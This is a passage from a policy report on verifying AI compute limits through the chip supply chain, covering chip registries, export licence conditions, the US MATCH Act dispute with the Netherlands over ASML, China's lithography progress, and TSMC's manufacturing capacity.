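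The records are most useful when they come from more than one country. Suppose memory makers record delivering 8.4 million HBM stacks to packaging plants in a quarter, and each processor uses eight. The packagers can have made at most 1.05 million processors. If they report one million good units and 30,000 scrapped, the memory for 20,000 processors is missing, and inspectors know where to start looking. To hide those processors, a packager in Taiwan would need help from a memory maker in South Korea or the United States. IAEA inspectors keep similar accounts of nuclear material.

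Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to looking for data centres, mainly because distributed training lets several distant sites work on one model. A state that wanted to hide a training run on 100,000 H100s could spread it over 20 sites with 5,000 chips each. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, and some 500 data centres worldwide already have more than 10 megawatts of capacity. Splitting the run might add 30 percent to its cost, which a government could afford. Most data centres also hold no AI chips, and some run classified networks that no state would open to foreigners.

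Scher and Thiergart still want both methods, since a site with more than 50,000 AI chips is hard to conceal. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) rank the measures similarly, based on the smallest violation each can detect. Tracking new chips works well even for small violations because every chip is on record from the day it leaves the plant. Searching for hidden facilities is the first measure to fail as violations get smaller, because satellites reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

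This leaves the chips that buyers already own. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of them to an owning company but has identified the buildings for only 15 percent. It attributes another 1.1 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to small known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. That could be enough for several very large clusters.

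Governments can find clusters better than a research group working from public sources, because they can compel owners to report and distributors to hand over sales records. The draft treaty gives them 120 days to find every cluster above its limit of 16 chips. Scher and colleagues, who wrote the treaty, expect this to be easy for sites with 100,000 chips, unclear at 1,000 and quite difficult below 100, a range that includes the smallest clusters the treaty covers.

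AI chips typically stay in use for only a few years, so if a registry covered all new chips from 2027, most of the unrecorded stock would be obsolete or broken by the early 2030s. This gives suppliers a reason to start recording chips before any treaty exists. Belfield thinks reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to begin. All of these companies are American except TSMC, which is Taiwanese, so Taiwan could start the registry alone but would need the US government's help to follow the chips to their final buyers.

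### Supply with conditions

A registry only produces information, but a supplier can add enforcement by refusing to sell chips to buyers who will not accept checks. The buyer declares who it is, what it wants the chips for and where it will keep them. In return it gets a licence with duties attached, and if it neglects those duties it gets no more chips.

The United States already does some of this. Data centres on a list of pre-approved foreign buyers have to keep inventory logs and report twice a year, according to Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. They rated other conditions that a licensing office could add within about a year:

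| Check | How it works | Maturity | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Auditors trace a sample of chips through the shipping papers | Relatively established | Low |
| Buyer checks | The exporter searches company records for hidden owners | Established | Medium |
| Video walkthrough | An auditor directs a live tour of the data centre | Relatively established | Medium |
| On-site inspection | Inspectors compare serial numbers with the records | Established | High |
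| Random return | The buyer must send back a chip at short notice | Novel | High |
| Response delay | Servers time the chip's reply to estimate where it is | Novel | High |

Even the established methods can fail. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the group shipped real servers to China on a large scale and put non-working replicas with copied serial-number stickers in their place. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to get the credentials of the company's representatives beforehand, check them on arrival, and test that the equipment works.

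Resale is another gap in enforcement. Nvidia sells partly through server makers and distributors, who pass chips on to many small resellers. Under American law, Nvidia is not liable for what a reseller does unless it knew the chips would be diverted or ignored warning signs. A reseller abroad is liable, but American officials may need its government's cooperation to inspect its records. The Bureau of Industry and Security also lacks staff and modern technology, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even the 450 million dollars requested for 2027 would solve this. A supplier or transit country could help close the gap by auditing its own resellers.

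Belfield argues that conditional supply could help enforce an agreement because stockpiled chips soon become outdated, so a developer that loses access to new ones falls behind within a few years. Conditional supply would disrupt little ordinary trade, since the most advanced AI chips are fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. Belfield also notes that each item on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the cartel-like body that restricts nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three.

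The penalty is still slow. As the example of a halt in the previous section showed, an offender keeps all the chips it has, and it could go on training with them.

Belfield accepts that the scheme would look unfair, because it would divide the world into states that are allowed advanced chips and states that are not. The UAE and Saudi Arabia might well resent this. Belfield also expects China to be outside the agency at first, so the Secure Chips Agreement would begin as an arrangement among American allies. Its advantage over ordinary export controls is that a state could regain access to chips by accepting the safeguards.

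An offer to sell chips in return for compliance will influence Beijing only if Beijing believes it. A supplier state cannot make that promise alone, because the US foreign direct product rule lets Washington block the sale. Supplier states can therefore do a lot to strengthen the threat of withholding chips, but very little to strengthen the reward for compliance unless Washington commits to the same terms. The reward also loses value as Chinese chips improve, since a Chinese developer with a decent domestic processor would be unlikely to accept foreign inspectors to get a slightly better one.

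### What a chip can report about itself

Inspectors are expensive and cannot be everywhere, so several proposals would have the chip do part of the work. The simplest feature is a location check. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a reply that takes t seconds there and back puts the chip at a distance

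d ≤ 200,000 × t / 2 kilometres.

If a chip replies to a server in Frankfurt within 10 milliseconds, it is within 1,000 kilometres of the server and so cannot be in Shanghai. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer. To cheat, the owner would have to extract the chip's secret key and let another device answer.

How ready location checks are depends on whom they have to stop. Avellar and Grunewald consider them feasible in about a year with the security features that current chips have. They have smugglers in mind, and against smugglers a check is worth having if it makes smuggling more expensive. It does little for chips in transit or in a warehouse, because it works only when a chip is running and connected. Scher and Thiergart assume an opponent with a state's resources and physical possession of the chip. They doubt that current chips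 would protect their keys against such an attack, and expect better ones to take at least two years. A year after that estimate, Scher and colleagues had seen no significant progress and still thought two to five years realistic. As of December 2026, location checks look usable for export licences but not for a treaty between rivals.

Checking what a chip is doing is hard, but one approach is to limit the connections between chips. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while answering users' questions in text requires much less data exchange. Inspectors could have operators divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow links between groups. Cameras would confirm that nobody changed the cables. Inspectors would not need to see any code, and the equipment exists today. However, the limits could hinder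 permitted uses such as generating video, and new training methods might get around them.

A more ambitious approach seals the AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a small secure processor that records or restricts its activity. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and fit to existing chips. Packaging plants in Taiwan would be a natural place to install it on new chips. Each government would have to be sure that the other had not put a back door in the device, so both would need to examine the design and test finished units. This would be a significant burden for TSMC, whose customers do not want outsiders to have access to their chips.

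Until these devices exist, people have to do the checking. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspection of data centres and chip plants as usable now, though hard to scale. It also cites an assessment that the strictest level of AI audit, which includes surprise visits and destructive tests of hardware samples, is not yet feasible.

### Terms for hosting a data centre

Before construction starts, a country that offers land and electricity for a data center can ask for inspections. It could make the grid connection conditional on a list of every chip on the site, cameras at the doors and racks, and reports on large customers and training runs. In an emergency, it could cut the power. The draft treaty would require much of this from all members, and suggests that inspectors should be able to reach a site from an international airport within 12 hours.

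A host could also provide a site for checking developers' claims about their work, which neither large power can easily provide for the other. One way to check a claim is to rerun part of the work and compare the results. This requires a data centre where both sides trust that the code won't leak, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". A third country could at least supply the building and the guards, but the chips would probably still be American designs, and Chinese engineers would want to take some apart to inspect them first.

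In the notes to their draft, Scher and colleagues mention a more drastic possibility. The United States and China could move important AI infrastructure to third countries, which would confiscate or destroy it if its owner left the agreement. The notation from the first section shows what this might achieve. Let V be the value of what a government keeps abroad, and q the probability that the host would really seize it. Breaking the limits then costs that government F = qV, whatever its rival does, and keeping them is the better choice when

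p > (B − C − F) / [(A − D) + (B − C)].

Suppose A − D is 1 and B − C is 3. Without a hostage, a government has to be more than 75 percent sure that its rival will comply. With a hostage and F equal to 1, it has to be only more than 50 percent sure.

Placing AI clusters abroad as security deters violations only if the host is expected to seize them. A host that relied on the United States for its defence would hesitate to seize an American cluster, and if Washington expected it to back down, the threat would have almost no deterrent effect. The United States and China are also unlikely to send their best clusters abroad, because of the risk of espionage. Scher and colleagues left the idea out of their treaty text and kept to milder deterrents.

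Competition between countries weakens ordinary hosting terms, because an operator that dislikes one country's conditions can build in another. Belfield compares countries that use lax rules to attract data centres to tax havens, and proposes that chip suppliers refuse to serve them. The strength of hosting terms would then depend on how far suppliers agreed on which countries were havens.

### A state that both sides trust

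Some middle powers might be useful because they have relations with both the United States and China. In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) focuses on "technological swing states", which have real technical capacity and have not tied themselves wholly to either country. Tran argues that regulators rely on procedures such as tests, audits and certificates because AI models are opaque. Nobody can fully explain why a large model gives a particular answer, companies have commercial reasons to keep the details secret, and tools that explain a model's output afterwards often contradict each other. When two rivals cannot verify each other's systems, Tran argues, a credible third state that runs such procedures gains influence.

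Tran compares three countries:

- South Korea delays and hedges. More than half of its chip exports went to China in 2024, while its security depends on the United States. After the American controls of 2022, it obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep equipping their Chinese plants. By mid-2025 Washington was considering withdrawing them.
- Singapore aligns selectively. It works with the United States, China and the EU on separate subjects, and its voluntary AI governance framework of 2019 has become a template for industry groups. Its strengths are in software, data and standards, which are easier to adapt to several partners than a chip plant.
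- India works on the terms of the debate. As host of the G20 in 2023, it moved discussion of AI towards development and inclusion, and similar language appeared in later negotiations.

None of the three governments has certified one large power's AI to the other's satisfaction. South Korea won an exemption for its own companies, but the threat to revoke it suggests that hedging gained it time more than influence. India changed the wording of declarations. Singapore comes closest, since companies and neighbouring governments already use its procedures, but a voluntary framework for business falls far short of inspecting an American or Chinese laboratory. Tran describes the study as an initial exploration and does not claim that the three governments planned their strategies. The study also covers rules for AI models but not chip inspections.

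Counting chips does not require anyone to understand a model. Inspectors who check serial numbers need access and honesty, and the United States and China may prefer to send their own. The draft treaty requires medium-sized training runs to have written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are physically present. Under the nuclear agreements of the early 1970s, Washington and Moscow relied on their own satellites and intelligence because the Soviet Union objected to inspections on its territory. Belfield points out that this monitoring needed no cooperation from the other side. Brokers are more likely to be useful where the United States and China cannot send their own people or will not let each other in.

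Beijing would not treat Taiwan as a party to a treaty, yet no chip registry would work without it. Scher and colleagues point to a precedent in nuclear inspections. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and IAEA inspectors visit its nuclear plants under a three-way agreement with the United States. A similar arrangement could put international inspectors in TSMC's factories without settling Taiwan's status.

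### Better algorithms and Chinese factories

All of these jobs depend on dangerous AI requiring many specialised chips, and that requirement is falling. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability drops by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 100,000 H100s today would need about 11,000 in two years, about 1,200 in four, and about 15 in eight, which is below the treaty's limit of 16.

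As a result, small errors in a registry would matter more each year. If suppliers lost track of 200,000 chips, about 1 percent of the present stock, those chips could support two such training runs today and about 18 in two years. Single inventions can also speed up progress. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought about two years' worth at once.

Scher and colleagues respond by proposing to restrict research on training methods as well as hardware. They concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but consider it necessary here. Without such restrictions, chip tracking can support an agreement for only a limited number of years before it needs another basis. With them, verification shifts from factories to the work of thousands of researchers, where suppliers mostly can no longer help.

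A more immediate problem is that foreign suppliers cannot count China's own chip production. The draft treaty would send inspectors to Chinese plants as well and halt production wherever they cannot track it, but this depends on China's consent. Koopmanschap and Barten are fairly confident that no state could build a secret plant for frontier chips in the next few years, because such plants are too large and complex. Uncounted chips are therefore likely to come from known factories that stay outside the system.

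Equipment makers could help inspectors check whether China declared all the chips it made. ASML has sold China many of the machines that print its chips, and its sales and service records would give an upper estimate of how many wafers Chinese factories could process. Inspectors could compare this estimate with Beijing's declared output. The estimate would become less accurate as Chinese companies replaced foreign machines with their own. It would also become less accurate if the Netherlands stopped ASML from servicing the machines already there, because the company's engineers would no longer see how the factories used them.

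## The Netherlands and lithography machines

ASML's engineers can see how Chinese factories use the company's machines only as long as governments let ASML service them. In early December 2026, the US Congress was close to passing a law that would give the United States control over that decision and much of ASML's other business in China.

### What ASML sells and who helps make it

ASML sells lithography machines, tools that measure the printed patterns, and maintenance, which brings in about a quarter of its revenue. The smallest detail a machine can print in one pass depends on the wavelength of its light (λ), the range of angles its optics can collect (NA), and a factor k for how well the factory runs the process:

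smallest detail = k × λ / NA

With k at 0.3, the best DUV machines (λ = 193 nanometres, NA = 1.35) can print features as small as about 43 nanometres, and standard EUV machines (λ = 13.5 nanometres, NA = 0.33) can print features as small as about 12 nanometres. Engineers call these DUV machines "immersion" machines because a film of water between the lens and the wafer raises their NA.

A chipmaker without EUV machines can still print a fine layer in several passes, shifting the pattern slightly each time. SMIC, China's largest foundry, has made 7-nanometre chips this way, a generation that TSMC reached in 2018. The extra passes take time and spoil more chips. Each pass must also line up accurately with the last, so governments based the export controls of 2023 and 2024 on overlay, the accuracy of that alignment.

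EUV light is much harder to work with. Air and glass absorb it, so the machine needs a vacuum inside and mirrors instead of lenses. Cymer's source fires a laser from the German company Trumpf at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second to make the light. Each mirror absorbs about 30 percent of the light that reaches it, so after ten mirrors only about 3 percent is left. Zeiss, another German company, polishes the mirrors so finely that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be about a tenth of a millimetre.

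A competitor would have to reproduce all of this for very few buyers. ASML sells around 50 EUV machines a year, mostly to five chipmakers. It spent more than €6 billion on EUV research over 17 years, and in 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung bought shares in the company to help pay for it. Nikon and Canon, its Japanese rivals, gave up on EUV. ASML bought its supplier Cymer in 2013 and owns almost a quarter of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes the mirrors, so a newcomer would also need new suppliers.

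ASML's sales reached a record €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its net profit rose to €5 billion from €2.1 billion a year earlier (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). ASML expects demand to exceed its planned supply in both 2027 and 2028, even though the company is expanding.

China accounted for nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, and ASML expects about 20 percent in 2026. At the third quarter's rate, that is around €2.3 billion a quarter. Because other customers are waiting for machines, losing China would probably cost ASML less now than it would have in 2023. But Chinese customers buy only DUV machines, and ASML cannot quickly convert a DUV production line to EUV.

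### What the MATCH Act would do

The MATCH Act is a bipartisan bill to make American allies restrict exports of chipmaking equipment as tightly as the United States does. Its sponsors argue that Chinese factories exploit the gaps between national rules, and that American toolmakers lose sales to foreign competitors as a result.

Three texts date from April 2026. They are the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), and a House rewrite, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). All three restrict sales in two ways:

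- Nobody could sell the most important equipment, including immersion DUV machines, to any factory in China without a licence, which officials would normally refuse. Factories that foreign companies already own there, such as Samsung's, are exempt.
- Chinese plants that make advanced chips, and Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment, could not get any item under US export law, including spare parts. As explained earlier, that takes in almost any machine with a chip inside.

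The bill also defines servicing broadly. It includes repairs, software updates, training and remote troubleshooting.

As introduced, the bill would work as follows:

1. Within 60 days, the Commerce and State Departments list the equipment and factories that the rules cover.
2. Meanwhile, they negotiate with the countries that make such equipment, mainly the Netherlands and Japan.
3. By day 150, they tell Congress which countries have matched the American rules.
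4. If a country has not, the Commerce Department must extend American controls to its exports. It can claim jurisdiction over the machines themselves or restrict the American parts inside them, such as Cymer's light sources.
5. The departments can extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the country is taking "concrete, verifiable steps" to comply.

If a country later matches the rules, Washington may lift its controls on that country's exports, but it must restore them within 60 days of finding that the country has materially weakened its rules.

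| | House bill | Senate bill | House rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days |
| Longest extension | 90 days | 90 days | 60 days |
| Judging allies | One list of countries that have not complied | Country by country, after certifying that diplomacy has failed | One list of countries that have not complied |
| Licences to sell | Refusal | Refusal | Presumption of refusal, which a strong case can overcome |
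| Licences to service | Refusal | Refusal | Required, with no set answer |
| Expiry | After five years | None | After five years |

The Senate bill gives allies more leeway because officials must show that they exhausted diplomacy and that further delay would harm national security, but it has no expiration date. The House rewrite gives allies up to 300 days with the extension, compared with 240 under either original bill, but forbids extensions that would harm American companies' technological lead over allied competitors.

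Congressional leaders want to attach the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott backed this for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). In *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, Faisal (2026) describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed. The negotiated version keeps the 150 days but requires American permission for servicing instead of banning it.

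As of 5 December, Congress had not passed the defence bill, and it would still need President Trump's signature. If Trump signed it on 20 December, the 150 days would end on 19 May 2027.

### The Dutch and European response

The Dutch government objects mainly to the bill's reach beyond American borders. A foreign ministry spokesperson called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). On 26 November, trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do any business in China if the bill passed. He also called the issue a matter of national interest (Nieuws.nl, 2026, *Kabinet over Match Act*).

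In December, the lower house of the Dutch parliament wrote to the US Congress to object to the MATCH Act, a step that Nieuws.nl's *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS exportbeperkingen ASML te stoppen* (2026) describes as unusual. The house argued that Washington risks undermining the technological lead it wants to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Rob Jetten then announced his own direct appeal.

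ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, similarly argues that limiting sales will only push Chinese rivals to build their own machines faster. ASML has an obvious interest in saying so, and China was already spending heavily on its own machines. But a factory that can still buy from ASML has less reason to put up with an unreliable domestic machine, so a full ban would probably bring Chinese toolmakers customers they would not otherwise get.

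So far, the Dutch have mostly used protest and persuasion. Sjoerdsma says the cabinet is preparing for the bill to pass and working closely with the EU, which has the power to retaliate because it sets trade policy for its members.

The EU's most relevant tool is the Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023. It allows the EU to retaliate when another country uses or threatens trade or investment measures to force a policy choice on the EU or a member state. The MATCH Act fits this description quite well, since it would impose American controls on Dutch exports unless The Hague changes its rules. The European Commission first examines the case, normally within four months. National governments then have about eight to ten weeks to decide by qualified majority whether the measure is coercion. If negotiations fail, the Commission can impose tariffs, restrict exports, exclude American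 companies from public contracts, or limit their services, investments and intellectual property rights.

Examination and a vote would take about six months, which is longer than the 150 days. The EU could start earlier, because the instrument also covers threats. The instrument was nearly tested in January 2026, when Trump threatened tariffs over Greenland and several European politicians called for its use. Trump withdrew the threat before the EU acted.

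Retaliation could increase Washington's losses from the MATCH Act, but it could not make Cymer ship light sources to ASML. To get Washington to drop the policy, the EU would have to impose a loss, L(t), greater than K, the value Washington places on the policy. K appears to be high, since both parties support the bill.

The EU could instead use its 1996 blocking statute to forbid ASML to comply. It did this for American sanctions on Iran in 2018, but large European companies left Iran anyway because they feared losing the American market more than they feared European fines. ASML would face an even harder choice because it depends on American parts.

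### What China did over Nexperia

Beijing is also putting pressure on the Dutch. It has denounced the plan to add the bill to the defence package as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*), and it has already shown that it can harm a Dutch chip company.

Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes simple, cheap chips that carmakers use by the hundred in every vehicle. Its owner is Wingtech, a Chinese company on the US trade blacklist. On 29 September 2025, Washington extended the blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed firms. The next day, the Dutch government used a 1952 law to give itself the power to block or reverse Nexperia's decisions, citing fears that the company's technology and production would leave Europe. A week later, an Amsterdam court suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive.

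On 4 October, Beijing banned exports of the chips that Nexperia finishes in China, about 70 percent of its output. Within weeks, carmakers warned of shutdowns, and Honda cut production in North America. China began to grant exemptions in November, after Trump and Xi reached a trade truce, and on 19 November the Dutch minister suspended the order. The court's measures against the chief executive stayed in place, and the Dutch and Chinese halves of the company continued to dispute wafer deliveries.

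China's Nexperia ban worked within weeks because it cut off finished parts that factories needed every day. A halt to new ASML machines would work far more slowly. The ban also hurt German and Japanese carmakers, which gave their governments a reason to press The Hague. Beijing could do much the same with rare earths.

China's need for ASML's servicing and parts has probably discouraged it from attacking the company directly. If the United States refused every servicing licence, China would have much less to lose by attacking ASML.

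### How close Chinese machines are

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, China's main lithography company, has long sold machines for 90-nanometre chips, a generation that leading chipmakers introduced in the early 2000s. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing an immersion DUV machine from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai start-up. Even if the test succeeds, SMIC will still be some way from running dozens of such machines around the clock.

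The most detailed account of China's EUV development is a December 2025 Reuters investigation. It describes a prototype in Shenzhen that former ASML engineers helped build, partly with components from older machines. The prototype filled almost a whole factory floor and generated EUV light but had not yet produced a working chip. The Chinese government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

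Going from a first working chip to mass production also takes time. ASML had an EUV prototype in 2001, but chips made with the technology did not reach the market in volume until 2019. China can move faster because it knows that the method works and has hired people who have done it before. Its greatest difficulty is probably the optics, since Zeiss took decades to learn to make the mirrors. China is therefore unlikely to reach volume production before the early 2030s.

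### Four trajectories

The likelihoods below are rough judgements for the period to the end of 2029. Chinese machines could mature under any of the other trajectories, so the figures do not add up to 100 percent.

| Trajectory | Signs to watch | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| US law governs ASML's sales | Trump signs the defence bill with the MATCH Act in it; The Hague publishes matching rules before the deadline; the Commerce Department writes to ASML about its obligations | About 70 percent |
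| The Dutch keep control with EU backing | Congress drops the bill; the Commission opens an anti-coercion case; The Hague licenses sales that Washington would refuse | About 15 percent |
| Chinese machines mature | SMIC orders Chinese immersion machines in bulk; ASML's China sales fall without new controls; the EUV prototype prints working chips | About 45 percent for immersion DUV, 10 percent for EUV |
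| The Hague attaches safety or reporting terms | Dutch licences mention AI; ASML reports its installed machines to an outside body; the Dutch offer this in talks on Britain's Manchester Compact | About 5 percent |

### If US law governs ASML's sales

Under the MATCH Act, the Dutch government could either match the American rules and refuse the licences itself or leave American officials to refuse them. It chose to match in 2024 and would probably do so again after protesting, since it would at least keep handling the licences and retain some discretion.

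The effect on motive is mixed. A longer American lead would give American developers more room to slow down, and Amodei thinks they have little. For Beijing, worse machines would reduce both the value of racing (B) and the value of holding back while the United States races (C). The confidence Beijing needs before it accepts limits depends on the gap between B and C, and it isn't obvious which would fall more.

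Enforcement would be weaker because Washington would find it harder to offer looser controls as a reward. The April texts tie the removal of controls to what allies do and do not provide for relief if China accepts limits on frontier AI. Officials could still approve individual licences, especially under the House rewrite, but a president would need Congress to trade the whole package for an agreement. The five-year expiry in the House texts would at least force a new debate.

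Outsiders' ability to check Chinese chip factories would depend on how the Commerce Department handled servicing. Under the negotiated version of the bill, the department could license ASML's engineers to stay in those factories. If it refused, outsiders would lose access to what the engineers can see there. The bill would hardly change coverage, because it restricts factories in China and a few other adversaries and doesn't affect data centres in third countries.

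### If the Dutch keep control

This trajectory requires Washington to hold back, because neither Dutch law nor EU retaliation can replace American parts. Congress could drop the bill at the last moment, or Trump could trade it away in talks with Xi or with Brussels.

Dutch freedom to set export policy without US interference would help enforcement the most. The Netherlands could then offer China lithography machines and servicing on condition that it kept to an AI safety agreement, and China would have some reason to believe the offer. But the Dutch government would be more likely to use this freedom to protect ASML's revenue, and unconditional sales would give China no reason to accept limits.

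ASML's engineers would stay in Chinese factories, which would help in checking compliance with an AI safety agreement. The motive for an agreement would weaken slightly, because the US would see its lead shrinking with an ally's help and might become less willing to restrain its own companies. Coverage would improve a little if the EU began to treat export licences for chipmaking equipment as a common policy.

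### If Chinese machines mature

The Senate bill has a useful definition of maturity, based on whether Chinese machines are comparable and whether production is sufficient. A Chinese machine is comparable if advanced chipmakers outside China and the other listed countries would be as willing to use it as the market leader's. Production is sufficient if it meets 75 percent of the listed countries' demand. For immersion DUV, China could meet the production standard well before the comparability standard, because its factories would accept a worse machine if they could not buy a better one.

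This trajectory would do the most damage to checking and enforcement. Foreign suppliers would have nothing important left to withhold from China, and their sales records would no longer show how many chips it could make. China could also export machines to countries outside an agreement, which would reduce coverage. These effects would be gradual, because with immersion DUV alone, Chinese factories would make fewer chips than TSMC, at a higher cost.

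Mature Chinese lithography machines might give the United States more reason to seek an agreement. Racing looks attractive to Washington as long as it believes it can keep China behind by denying it equipment, and Chinese machines would weaken that belief. Similarly, the first nuclear arms talks began in 1969, when the Soviet Union was close to matching the American missile force. But if China expected to catch up soon, it might prefer to wait and negotiate later from a stronger position.

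### If The Hague attaches safety or reporting terms

Export licences can carry conditions, so the Dutch government could approve a machine or a service visit only if the factory reported what it made. ASML could also give an inspection body the sales and service records mentioned in the previous section.

An estimate of AI processor output based on machine records alone would be much too loose to catch cheating. Suppose an immersion machine exposes 250 wafers an hour and runs 80 percent of the time, making about 1.75 million passes a year. If each wafer of AI processors needs 35 immersion passes, one machine could handle about 50,000 finished wafers a year. With 60 processors on each wafer and half of them working, that is 1.5 million processors a year. Actual output would be far lower, because real factories also make phone chips and need many other tools and a great deal of memory. Inspectors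 would need the factory's own logs, showing which products it printed and when.

Chinese factories are unlikely to hand over such logs to get a Dutch licence unless Beijing has already accepted an agreement. Reporting terms would therefore be a good way to check compliance with an agreement once it existed, but would do little to bring one about. They would also add a modest penalty, since ASML could suspend servicing at a factory that stopped reporting.

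The Dutch government could set the same terms for EUV buyers, which would cover most of the world's advanced AI chips outside China. But those buyers are TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix, Intel and Micron, so the terms would apply to American companies and to suppliers that American developers depend on. This could work fairly well with Washington's support, but without it the Netherlands would risk the retaliation it has spent years avoiding. Its current dispute with Washington is about sovereignty and sales, so a Dutch government would probably attach safety terms only if the United States and China had both asked for them.

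## Taiwan and the manufacture of AI chips

An EUV machine's usefulness depends on the factory that runs it, and TSMC's factories make nearly all AI processors. Most of TSMC's plants are on the west coast of Taiwan, which Beijing claims and has never ruled out taking by force.

### How one company came to make them

Morris Chang founded TSMC in 1987 to make chips only for other companies. Samsung and Intel also sell their own chips, so a chip designer that hires them shares its plans with a possible competitor. TSMC has no such conflict, and each new customer helped pay for the next generation of technology.

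Samsung and Intel own EUV machines too. They have had more trouble with yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. If defects land at random, a simple formula gives the yield:

yield = e^(−D × A)

Larger chips are more likely to contain a defect. A phone processor covers about 1 square centimetre and a large AI processor about 8. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 90 percent of the phone chips work but only 45 percent of the AI chips. With twice as many defects, the figures are 82 and 20 percent. A foundry with the higher defect rate can still make phone chips at a profit, but it produces less than half as many working AI chips. Designers reduce the losses by adding spare circuits and selling chips with some parts switched off.

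Packaging favours TSMC for a similar reason, because a mistake at that stage can ruin a finished processor and all the memory beside it.

### Why a fab takes years to copy

TSMC chief executive C.C. Wei said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that developing a new process, building the capacity and reaching full production now takes five to seven years.

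A new chip fab can take years to open, partly because installing the equipment and qualifying the production line are slow. TSMC chose its Arizona site in 2020 and postponed the opening in 2023 because it could not find enough workers who could install the equipment. It sent technicians from Taiwan, and volume production began in late 2024. TSMC finished the building for its second Arizona fab in 2025 but does not expect volume production until the third quarter of 2027. After the equipment arrives, a chipmaker may need up to a year to qualify the production line, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab* (2025). Making an advanced chip takes more than 1,000 steps. If each of 1,000 steps succeeded 99.9 percent of the time, only 37 percent of wafers would come through undamaged.

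Customers then have to test their own designs on the new line. The fab also needs nearby suppliers of very pure chemicals, gases and spare parts, a network that Taiwan has built over decades. TSMC expects its foreign fabs to reduce its gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points at first and by 3 to 4 points later.

Taiwan's chip manufacturing can be copied abroad. The City of Phoenix reports that yields at the first Arizona fab are comparable to those in Taiwan. The obstacle is the time copying takes, more than any know-how that cannot be transferred.

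### Where the capacity is

Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing process after a length in nanometres (nm), though the number no longer matches the size of any part of the chip. TSMC's newest process in volume production is 2 nm, and A16 and A14 come next.

| Place | What TSMC makes there in December 2026 | Share of TSMC's capacity at 3 nm and below | Rough share in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
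| Taiwan | All its 3 nm and 2 nm chips, and nearly all its CoWoS packaging | 100% | 85% |
| Arizona | 4 nm chips | 0% | 10% |
| Japan | Older types, such as image sensors | 0% | 5% |
| Germany | Nothing at the leading edge; the plant is for car and industrial chips | 0% | 0% |

The 2030 figures assume that TSMC will have fifteen equally large leading-edge fabs running in Taiwan, two in Arizona and one in Japan. The total for Taiwan is a guess, but the Arizona timetable supports the small American share. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) gives the end of the decade as the target for 2 nm and A16 production at the third fab. It gives no target date for the fifth, where construction began on 4 December.

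The shift is larger over the longer term. Once TSMC has built all the fabs it has announced, about 30 percent of its capacity at 2 nm and below should be in Arizona. Similarly, a 2024 projection by the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group put the American share of world capacity below 10 nm at 28 percent in 2032, and Taiwan's at 47 percent.

The often-quoted figure of 92 percent for Taiwan's share of advanced capacity is from 2021.

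Nvidia's current Blackwell chips use a 4 nm process, so TSMC can make them in Arizona. Their successor, Rubin, uses 3 nm, and TSMC can make it only in Taiwan until the second Arizona fab opens. In *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix*, TSMC executive Kevin Zhang says the company aims to offer CoWoS, its advanced packaging technology, in Arizona "before 2029". Until then, most AI chips made in Arizona have to be flown to Taiwan for packaging. TSMC is adding two more packaging plants in Chiayi, in southern Taiwan.

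### The terms with Washington

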